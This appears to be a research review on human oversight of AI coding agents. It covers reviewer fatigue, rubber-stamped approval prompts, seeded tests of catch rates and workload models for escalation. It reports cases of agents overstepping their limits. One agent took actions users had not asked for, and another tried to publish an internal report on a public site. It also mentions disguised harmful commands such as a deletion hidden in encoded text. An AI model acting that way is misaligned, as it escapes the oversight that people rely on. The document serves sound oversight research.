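*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.34 errors per 1,000 examinations in shifts with 19 or fewer examinations, and 3.03 in shifts with 67 to 90. The paper gives the second rate as "226% higher", but it is 2.26 times the first, or 126% higher. The researchers recommend a limit of 19 to 26 examinations per shift. They chose the cut-off points that best separated low from high error rates in their own data, and they did not account for the length of the shift or the difficulty of the scans,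 so the study doesn't justify using 26 as a limit for approval prompts.

The evidence from night work, where the effect of fatigue might be expected to be clearest, is mixed. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, found more major discrepancies at night. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) gives the rates, which differ by type of scan. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* describes a study by Patel and colleagues in which 32 radiologists in advanced training read 10,090 body scans. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, counted how often senior radiologists at a Shanghai hospital corrected 14 junior colleagues in ways that could affect treatment.

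| Study and type of scan | Day | Night | Difference at night per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT | 0.13% | 0.14% | 0.1 more |
| Zhou and colleagues: MRI and CT of blood vessels | 0.15% | 0.23% | 0.8 more |
| Patel and colleagues: body CT | 2% | 3% | 10 more |
| Wu and colleagues: emergency scans, mostly CT | 25.1% | 21.9% | 32 fewer, possibly by chance |

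The rates can't be compared between studies because each study defined and detected errors differently. Within the first study, though, the gap was much wider for complex scans, and the paper suggests keeping those for the daytime where possible. A company could also avoid asking a reviewer to judge a change to a live database at three in the morning if the change can wait.

In Shanghai, the correction rate also fell during shifts, from 28.9% to 22.2% by day and from 22.9% to 19.0% by night. Junior radiologists had fewer scans per hour at night and at least 24 hours of rest beforehand, so they may have worked more carefully. But Wu and colleagues point out that senior radiologists may also have tired and corrected less, in which case the measured error rate would have fallen because the checking got worse. The same could happen if a company judged its agents by how often a tired reviewer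 refused their requests.

Another exception is a study by Sammer and colleagues, described by Aquino and colleagues, in which paediatric radiologists had the lowest rate of flagged mistakes between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., even though they read the most scans per hour then. Radiologists who choose night work may cope with it unusually well, so the result may not apply to a programmer woken to answer an agent.

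### Long sessions without a drop in detection

Fatigue over a twelve-hour shift is different from the "vigilance decrement", a loss of attention during an hour or two of repetitive work. Researchers first noticed this decrement in the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 experts in England's breast cancer screening programme read mammograms (breast X-rays) from more than a million women, fewer than 1% of whom had a cancer detected at screening. The share of cancers the experts found did not fall as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. Their reading time fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds per woman, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell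 from 4.66% to 3.24%, so fewer healthy women had unnecessary tests.

The researchers attribute this to experts becoming more reluctant to recall women as a session went on. The experts had been very cautious at the start and recalled women readily, so the change mostly removed false alarms. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, found that unnecessary recalls fell by 10 per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases. Detected cancers also fell by 0.2 per 1,000, a 5% drop, though radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later.

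For approval prompts, the equivalent change would be a growing willingness to approve. This might do little harm if the reviewer started out refusing many harmless requests. But a reviewer who started out approving almost everything would have few unnecessary refusals left to correct, so further leniency would be more likely to let harmful actions through.

The English experts read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and chose their own pace and breaks. In an airport study, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked detected as many simulated weapons and other threats as those limited to 20 minutes, though the screeners' performance declined over time when images came quickly. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no sign that repeated decisions wore down staff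 on a national medical advice line. These findings suggest that a company needn't assume reviewers become unreliable after a fixed number of minutes or requests, though they don't show that reviewers can work safely for twelve hours.

### Breaks, rotation and relief

The evidence for the usual advice to take breaks is mixed. Aquino and colleagues report that the accuracy of trainee radiologists' reports declined with hours worked and improved after breaks. In the English screening programme, a break partly restored the higher recall rate, but experts did not find more cancers afterwards. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting experts choose when to take breaks instead of interrupting them on a fixed schedule.

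For night work, Aquino and colleagues recommend naps before and during the shift, and overlapping shifts so that someone can cover breaks. They also cite guidance from other fields that limits shifts to nine hours, with at least eleven hours between them and no more than three nights in a row. Rotating staff from days to evenings to nights appears to be easier on them than the reverse. Non-urgent work can wait for the daytime, when more staff are available.

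These remedies can overload other reviewers if a company doesn't also track each reviewer's load. Suppose three reviewers share 240 requests a day, or 80 each, which is as many as each can review properly in four hours. The company sends home one reviewer who has been up all night with a broken server. If nobody takes their place and agents keep sending requests, the other two receive 120 each and have two minutes for each request instead of three.

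A harness that automatically sent requests to the least tired reviewer could make the same mistake. It would have to check whether that reviewer had time for them and, if not, hold the requests or call in someone else.

A replacement also needs to know what the agent has been doing. The 2004 trial set aside an hour each evening for one intern to brief the next, but some teams did this poorly, and their night interns often didn't know details about patients admitted that day. A reviewer who takes over halfway through an agent's task might similarly approve the deletion of a backup without knowing that the original files are damaged.

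### What an agent can know about its reviewer

An agent's harness can count the requests a reviewer has answered, record when each answer came, measure the time since the last pause, and estimate how difficult the requests were. If several agents share a reviewer, they need a common count. Otherwise, each might treat its own ten requests as a light load when the reviewer has a hundred.

Hours on duty are harder to measure. A harness connected to the staff rota can look up when a shift began, but a programmer may have spent nine hours in meetings and writing code before the first approval prompt of the day. A gap between answers might be a rest or more work, such as an argument with a customer.

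An agent can usually only guess how much a reviewer has slept unless the reviewer says. Even then, people can misjudge their own state. Aquino and colleagues note that sleep-deprived people often don't notice "microsleeps", involuntary lapses into sleep that last a few seconds. Researchers can measure fatigue with questionnaires, reaction tests and eye movements, but Taylor-Phillips and Stinton concluded in 2019 that nobody knew which of these measures tracked radiologists' errors.

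Response time, which every harness can record, can be a misleading sign of fatigue. In one experiment, 12 radiologists looked for fractures after a day shift and after a night shift. After the night shift they were less accurate and spent longer on each case, 35.9 seconds compared with 24.8. The mammogram readers in England got faster during a session and found just as many cancers. An agent that treated slow answers as a sign of care and quick ones as a sign of fatigue would have been wrong about both groups.

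## What approval rates show and how to test whether reviewers are reading

A harness can record every answer a reviewer gives, but it can't measure how tired the reviewer is. The simplest summary of the answers is the approval rate, the share of requests the reviewer approves. In March 2026, Anthropic put the rate for Claude Code at 93%. By August it was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users click through prompts reflexively, although most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

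The catch rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, matters more for safety than the approval rate. Calculating it requires knowing which requests were harmful, and approvals alone don't show that.

### Why the approval rate reveals so little

Suppose agents send 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. One reviewer reads carefully and refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. Another refuses 2.8% of all requests at random, without reading them.

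| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 20 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 980 | 9.8 | 27.4 |
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.2% |

The careful reviewer lets two harmful actions through and the random one lets through 19 or 20, but their approval rates are the same. The rise in Claude Code's approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

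The approval rate also excludes every action for which the user has turned off prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run any code, which is nearly the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. If an agent runs 1,000 commands and a broad rule covers 900 of them, a user who refuses three of the other 100 has a 97% approval rate but has looked at a tenth of the commands at most.

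Anthropic also compares permission prompts with plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual permission prompts, so they don't approve everything Claude Code shows them. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject a harmless one because they prefer a different approach. Some of the gap would therefore remain even if users read every prompt.

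### What developers report about their approvals

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

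Developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code were not reliably more careful when approving the agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code later may not reveal damage from an action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

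Developers who knew of the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

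In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants said they became less careful as they got used to the agent. They clicked past prompts they recognised and sometimes skipped review entirely when short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or time pressure rather than growing trust in the agent.

Reviewers who read carefully can still approve a bad action if the approval prompt leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 problem reports and found 31 in which the prompt gave users too little information.

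Code review provides evidence over a longer period. Programmers submit changes to a shared project as "pull requests", which someone else reviews. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. They made 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

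Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, partly because reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less. But reviewers have less to comment on when the code is good, so an improvement in the agents would produce the same pattern. The study had no measure of code quality that could distinguish between the two explanations.

### The study of 1,053 testers

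A more direct approach is to show people a request that is certainly harmful and see whether they refuse it. Anthropic tried this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.

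Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. They did worst on the allowed commands, where a second opinion would have been most valuable.

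Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This is the closest evidence so far for Turan's assumption that reviewers become less reliable as requests pile up. But the decline explains only a small part of the failure. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate, they would still have caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands overall, instead of 13.6%.

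Some testers may not have recognised the command as dangerous. Others may have read it and not cared, because none of the files were theirs and a refusal might have slowed down a paid task. Developers protecting their own work have more reason to be careful. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual, so the study doesn't necessarily understate how careful developers are in practice.

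The decline during sessions may have causes other than fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would have put more careless people in the late group from the start. Testers may also have learned from dozens of harmless prompts to expect harmless ones in this environment.

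Alternatively, Anthropic's testers may still have recognised danger but become more willing to approve. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which 71 professional screeners examined X-rays of bags for an hour. Their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not decline. But when only one bag in eight contained a threat, they became less inclined to report threats as the session went on. Anthropic did not report how often its testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't tell from its results whether the same thing happened to them.

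Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the article announcing auto mode as the default. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, but the choice of commands favoured the automated check, which Anthropic designed to block clearly dangerous commands. A person might do relatively better when the danger depends on context, such as a request to delete branches that only the user knows are still needed.

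Data from real work partly address the problem of low stakes. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

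People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. It probably helped that the prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal.

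The results also varied greatly by action. 12% of these participants refused to let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that the user was travelling. A catch rate therefore means little without a description of the requests used to measure it.

Fewer prompts did not make Yan's participants more careful. A second group set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. The comparison is imperfect because the second group saw only the prompts that their own rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment.

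### Why people miss rare dangers

Harmful requests made up 39% of Yan's prompts, but they are a small minority in most real work. Experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray, suggest that rarity alone makes harmful requests harder to catch. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which people missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did.

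Caruso and colleagues attribute the extra misses to people demanding stronger evidence before they call something a target and giving up the search sooner. A reviewer of approval prompts might likewise dismiss a slightly odd web address or stop reading a script after the first few harmless lines.

Feedback can make the problem worse. In several studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned after each answer whether it was right. Many correct "nothing there" answers in a row presumably taught them to expect nothing. It is unclear how closely approval prompts resemble the tasks in these studies, since a reviewer may see that an approved command worked but not learn about a leak until much later, if ever.

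Most attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the task instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a T, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the original 250 without a noticeable increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, people mainly got better at finding the kind that appeared often in the added displays. If approval prompts work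 the same way, practice at spotting deletions may not help a reviewer notice a leak.

The extra displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. A company would need to add many fake requests to get a similar increase. Reading a command also differs from finding a letter, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The direction is still worrying, because if agents improve and harmful requests become rarer, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

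### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the company takes a request it knows to be harmful, makes it safe to approve, and places it among real ones to measure the catch rate. Airports have used the same idea for years. Their screening systems project stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether it was a projected image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the image.

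*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests, so the scores were useful. But screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower share than in the projected images, so a score on projected images shouldn't be read as the share of real items a screener would catch.

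One reason may be that some projected images are easy to recognise as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the tests. A seeded request to delete a database that doesn't exist would have the same flaw.

A company could adapt the method to approval prompts as follows:

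1. Write harmful requests that resemble real incidents. At Anthropic, for example, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A test could use the same request with a fictional report.
2. Include harmless requests that look similar, such as an upload to an approved internal site, and record how many the reviewer refuses. Otherwise someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score.
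3. Place the tests at random points in the day. Record how many requests the reviewer has already answered and how many are waiting.
4. Have the harness cancel the test action whatever the reviewer answers, and then reveal the test, so that nobody spends an hour investigating a leak that never happened.

The harmless requests help separate a loss of ability from a greater willingness to approve. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, measures ability as d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the catch rate, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones in the morning, then 60% and 1.3% in the afternoon. In both cases d′ is about 2.5. By this measure, the reviewer can tell them apart as well as before but needs stronger evidence to refuse.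 The formula assumes that harmful and harmless cases vary equally in how suspicious they look. Buser found that this was not true of baggage X-rays and recommends a modified formula for them.

### How many tests are enough

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 30 seeded requests, or 80%. A standard formula for the 95% range, the Wilson interval, is

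(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 30, the range is roughly 63% to 90%. The reviewer might miss one harmful request in ten, or more than one in three. After 240 catches in 300 tests, the range would be about 75% to 84%.

The reviewer in the hypothetical company can examine 80 requests a day. If 3% of these were tests, 30 tests would take about 12 or 13 working days. Detecting a decline over the course of a day would take longer, because each part of the day needs enough tests of its own. If the reviewer caught 13 of 15 early tests and 11 of 15 late ones, the difference could easily be chance. A company with several reviewers can pool their results to get an answer sooner.

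Tests can also become too common compared with real harmful requests. If one real request in 1,000 were harmful and 3% of all requests were tests, a harmful-looking request would be a test about 30 times out of 31. Reviewers might stop taking such requests seriously. Buser and colleagues describe a similar risk at airports, where screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it projected nothing.

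That is one reason airports also carry out covert tests. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. To test the review of an agent's actions, a colleague could send the agent a harmful request through the usual channel and see whether the reviewer stops it, as long as the harness blocks the action even if the reviewer approves it.

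### Other signs of attention

Everyday records can supplement the tests, if anyone keeps them. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. Mitchell and colleagues propose several signs to track, including review time, disagreement with the agent and requests for more information. Each can mislead if taken alone:

| What to record | Possible warning | Harmless explanation |
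|---|---|---|
| Review time against difficulty | A long script gets no more time than a one-line command | The reviewer already knows the script |
| Refusals by position in the session | Refusals fall although the mix of requests stays the same | The reviewer has learned which requests are safe |
| Requests for more information | The reviewer asks no questions even when the stakes are high | The prompts have become clearer |
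| A colleague's second look at approved requests | The colleague would have refused several | The two disagree about acceptable risk |

Nobody can read a 200-word script in two seconds, so an approval that fast is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read it, unless they had seen it before. A slow approval is much weaker evidence that they did read it. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time from a pull request's submission to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell, probably because requests waited longer in the queue. A harness should therefore start timing when the reviewer opens a request, not when the agent sends it.

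Of these checks, only the second look can directly find mistakes on real requests. It works best on a random sample of approvals, because a sample of suspicious ones would exaggerate the error rate. The colleague should also answer before seeing the first reviewer's decision, which might influence them.

### The costs of measuring reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge their performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to improve their scores without reviewing any better. They could refuse anything doubtful if only the catch rate counted, or leave each prompt open while doing something else if review time counted. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and the European Union requires extra training for those who fall below a set level.

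Scores for individuals also need far more tests than most companies could collect quickly. Buser and colleagues measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of luck. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, and reaching that took an average of 214 tests per screener at the airport they studied. At 2.4 tests a day, a reviewer would need 89 working days, or more than four months. Until then, it would be fairer to use the results to adjust the load or the prompts for a whole team than to discipline one person.

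The tests also take up some of the reviewer's attention. At three minutes each, 2.4 tests use about seven minutes of a four-hour day. That is a small share, but the company has to count the tests towards the limit of 80 or it will overload the reviewer. If developers train their agents on approvals, they also need to keep the test answers out of the training data.

A programmer who works alone has no employer to run the tests, so the maker of the coding agent would have to insert fake requests into the programmer's own work, and should ask permission first. The tests would still work if the programmer agreed in general to occasional ones. The screeners at the European airport knew that the system was testing them, but not which bag would be the next test.

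## How to choose how many requests to send

A company can use seeded tests to measure how the catch rate changes as reviewers receive more requests. If it also estimates how much harm each action might do, it can work out how many requests to send.

### The value of one more request

The calculation starts with each action's expected harm, v, which is the probability that the action is harmful multiplied by the loss if it is. In units of $100, an action with a 20% chance of causing a $5,000 loss has v = 10, as does one with a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss. The company ranks the day's candidates from highest to lowest v and escalates the first n.

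Suppose a reviewer who receives n requests catches a share c(n) of the harmful ones, and let S(n) be the sum of v over all n actions sent for review. The reviewer then averts c(n) × S(n) of harm on average. The remaining actions go ahead without review.

Adding the nth request has two effects. The reviewer might catch harm in the new request, which is worth c(n) × v(n). But if the extra request makes the reviewer less careful, the catch rate on all the others falls from c(n−1) to c(n). The new request is therefore worth sending only if

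c(n) · v(n) > [c(n−1) − c(n)] · S(n−1)

Each request reduces the attention reviewers give to the others, so the benefit of reviewing it has to outweigh the harm from that reduction. For example, a request to run routine tests might take only five seconds to approve and still do more harm than good if the reviewer already has 20 requests to delete customer data.

### The same 200 actions with two reviewers

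Suppose that of the company's 200 candidates a day, 20 have v = 10, 60 have v = 1 and 120 have v = 0.1, for a total v of 272. One reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests when there are up to 20 requests. Each further request lowers that catch rate by half a percentage point, down to a minimum of 10%. A second reviewer is the same except that the catch rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points per further request.

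| Requests sent | Expected harm under review | Fast fall: catch rate | Fast fall: harm averted | Slow fall: catch rate | Slow fall: harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.90 | 180 | 0.90 | 180 |
| 80 | 260 | 0.60 | 156 | 0.84 | 218 |
| 200 | 272 | 0.10 | 27 | 0.72 | 196 |

The company should send the first reviewer 20 requests. A 21st would add 0.895 × 1, or about 0.9, but subtract 0.005 × 200, or 1.0. For the second reviewer, a 21st request would subtract only 0.2, so the company should continue to 80 requests. It should stop there because the 81st would add 0.08 and subtract 0.26.

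The company originally calculated 80 requests by dividing four hours by three minutes. Both reviewers have time for that many, but only one of them should get 80.

Filling reviewers to capacity also averts slightly less than the best loads, which are 20 requests for the first reviewer and 80 for the second. If the company wants a catch rate of at least 80%, their capacities are 40 and 120 requests, and those loads would avert 176 and 211.

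The best number of requests depends on how quickly the catch rate falls as the company sends more, which the company has to measure. With these 200 actions, it should send 20 requests if the catch rate falls by more than about 0.0045 per request, somewhere between 20 and 80 if it falls by about 0.0028 to 0.0045, and 80 if it falls by about 0.0003 to 0.0028. Sending all 200 is best only if the catch rate barely falls.

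The company can choose between 20 and 80 without knowing the whole curve. Sending 80 is better if the catch rate at 80 is more than 77% of the catch rate at 20, because 200/260 is 0.77. About 50 seeded tests would usually be enough to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 84%. At 2.4 tests a day, that takes 21 working days. If the ratio is close to 77%, the choice matters little because either choice averts about the same harm.

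The company should calculate the total for every possible n instead of deciding whether to continue based on the next request alone. The first reviewer's catch rate reaches its floor at 180 requests, so by the rule every request after that is worth sending. But the total averted at that point is 27, far below the 180 that the company could have averted.

As requests increase, the catch rate can also drop suddenly to zero if users switch on automatic approval, which lets every request through, however dangerous. Of the 290 problem reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined, 80 involved users who had done this. A company that measured only the people still answering prompts would miss these users and overestimate how many requests its users tolerate.

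The best number of requests also changes as agents do more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. Each decision is safer, but harmful approvals rise by half. Suppose the company's agents also propose three times as many actions, each with half the expected harm. Total expected harm rises from 272 to 408. The best number of requests for the first reviewer rises from 20 to 60, and the harm that gets past the reviewer or skips review rises from 92 to 198. Sending 60 requests limits the harm, but the company would need more reviewers to bring it back to 92.

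### Whether extra requests affect the earlier ones

In this calculation, sending 200 requests lowers the catch rate on all 200, including the first. That fits a reviewer who sees a long queue and hurries from the start, or one who has become habituated over previous weeks and begins each morning expecting harmless requests.

Fatigue works differently, because being tired at the 150th request can't make the reviewer miss something in the first. Suppose the company sends the most dangerous requests first, and each request gets the catch rate for its own place in the queue. With the fast-falling curve, sending all 200 would then avert about 229 instead of 27. The last requests would get a poor review, but that is better than no review, so adding a request at the end would never make things worse.

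The argument that fewer requests can be safer therefore holds only if the number of requests affects the whole day's reviews, or if dangerous requests can arrive after the reviewer has already used up attention on harmless ones. The second condition is common, because agents work all day and nobody knows in the morning what they will ask in the afternoon.

A company can check the first condition by comparing catch rates for the first 20 requests on quiet and busy days. If the rates are the same, it should focus on sending dangerous requests early. If the rate is lower on busy days, it should send fewer requests.

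### Sharing out a fixed workload

Researchers worked on a similar problem before agents became common. Learning to defer is a machine-learning method that decides which cases a model handles and which go to a person. Many versions send each case to whoever is most likely to be right, so an expert who is better than everyone else at everything gets every case.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, added a limit for each person. Their system, DeCCaF, checks bank account applications for fraud in three steps:

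1. A model estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates the probability that each analyst would judge that application correctly. It learns from past decisions and needs only one analyst's answer for each application.
3. A solver assigns a batch of cases, such as a day's work, to the analysts and the first model. It looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions, while giving each case to one decision-maker and keeping everyone within their limit.

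Both models give more weight in training to expensive mistakes. In the main scenarios, one missed case of fraud cost about as much as 17.5 false alarms. Only the third step uses the workload limits, so when an analyst is away, a manager can change them without retraining anything.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with nine simulated analysts, who were more likely to err on some kinds of application than others. They used a public dataset of a million synthetic applications based on real ones, and 1.1% of the synthetic applications were fraudulent. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and did significantly better than an earlier learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios.

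In the sixth scenario, where the penalty for false alarms was very small, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs. The second model could not reliably predict when an analyst would be right in that scenario, even after training on about 2,900 decisions from each analyst. A company with 80 reviews a day would need more than seven weeks to collect that many from one reviewer, and might still learn little about which requests that reviewer handles well.

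DeCCaF can divide a given workload among people, but a manager has to decide how large that workload should be, because DeCCaF treats analysts as equally accurate on their first and last cases of the day.

Alves and colleagues also point out that the best analysts might get the hardest cases, make more mistakes as a result and look worse in their performance reviews. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new training data.

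### Adding fatigue to the model

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let accuracy change with the number of cases a person has handled. In their system, FALCON, people first warm up and then tire. If a(m) is a person's accuracy after m cases, the two phases are

a(m) = a_start + (a_peak − a_start) · (m/m_peak)², up to the peak

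a(m) = a_low + (a_peak − a_low) / (1 + e^(k(m − m_half))), after it

Here m_peak is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, m_half is the number at which it has fallen halfway to its lowest level, and k sets how steeply it falls. In one of the paper's examples, for a session of 200 images, accuracy starts at 90% and reaches 100% at image 10. It is still about 98% at image 50, but drops to 85% at image 75 and 72% at image 100.

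FALCON models case assignment as a constrained Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next and the whole series must stay within set limits. At each step, FALCON assigns the current image to the person or the AI model, based on the image and how many the person has already handled. A correct answer earns one point. Assigning an image to the person raises their count by one, which changes how accurate they will be next time.

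A software policy learns from many simulated sessions. It might let the model answer a moderately difficult image, at some risk of a wrong answer, so that the person is still fresh for a harder one. A method that looks at one case at a time can't save the person's attention for later cases.

Zhang and colleagues set both a ceiling and a floor on the person's share of the work. For example, the person might handle between 55% and 65% of the images. During training, the policy maximises

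points − λ₁ · max(0, share − ceiling) − λ₂ · max(0, floor − share)

The penalty weight λ₁ grows while the person's share is too high, and λ₂ grows while it is too low. The floor stops the policy from avoiding fatigue by removing the person altogether, which a ceiling alone would allow. But both limits apply to the average over many sessions, so the person's share could still fall below the floor in a single session. Meeting the floor also doesn't show how well the person examined the cases they were sent.

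The researchers tested FALCON on four sets of images. They scored each method by its accuracy averaged over every split of the work, from all human to all AI:

| Images | FALCON | Best of four earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Photographs sorted by emotion (Flickr10K) | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Microscope images of collagen fibres (MiceBone) | 86.1 | 84.6 |

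FALCON's advantage was larger when people tired faster. On the everyday objects, with each method trained for the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON led by 0.8 points when people stayed accurate, 3.8 when they tired normally and 5.0 when they tired rapidly. When people stayed accurate, dividing the work between them and the AI was also no better than giving it all to one or the other. Modelling fatigue is therefore worth the effort only if people tire considerably.

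Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the people in these tests were simulated. For the section headed "Real-world Human Studies", they gave their simulated experts a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best when they tested these experts on the colon images.

Even the borrowed 1997 curve may not be typical, since detection didn't fall during long sessions in the much larger English screening programme. A policy built on that curve would have needlessly taken cases away from the English experts.

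FALCON makes two other simplifications that matter for approval prompts. It treats every case as equally tiring, so approving a one-line command would use as much attention as reading a long script. Its score also weights misses and false alarms equally. Ten of the company's 200 candidates are harmful, so a reviewer who approved everything would be 95% accurate despite missing all ten.

### Turan's model for agent actions

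Turan studied reviewer fatigue together with the unequal seriousness of different errors for AI agents, using 125 actions such as installing a package or deploying code. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Twenty-three of the 125 actions were disguised or adversarial, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text, and another 12 looked alarming but were harmless.

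A guard scored each action from 0 to 100 for risk and escalated those at or above a threshold. The scores separated dangerous actions from safe ones so poorly that the guard could catch every dangerous action only by escalating almost every safe one too.

The simulated reviewer's reliability at the ℓth request is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

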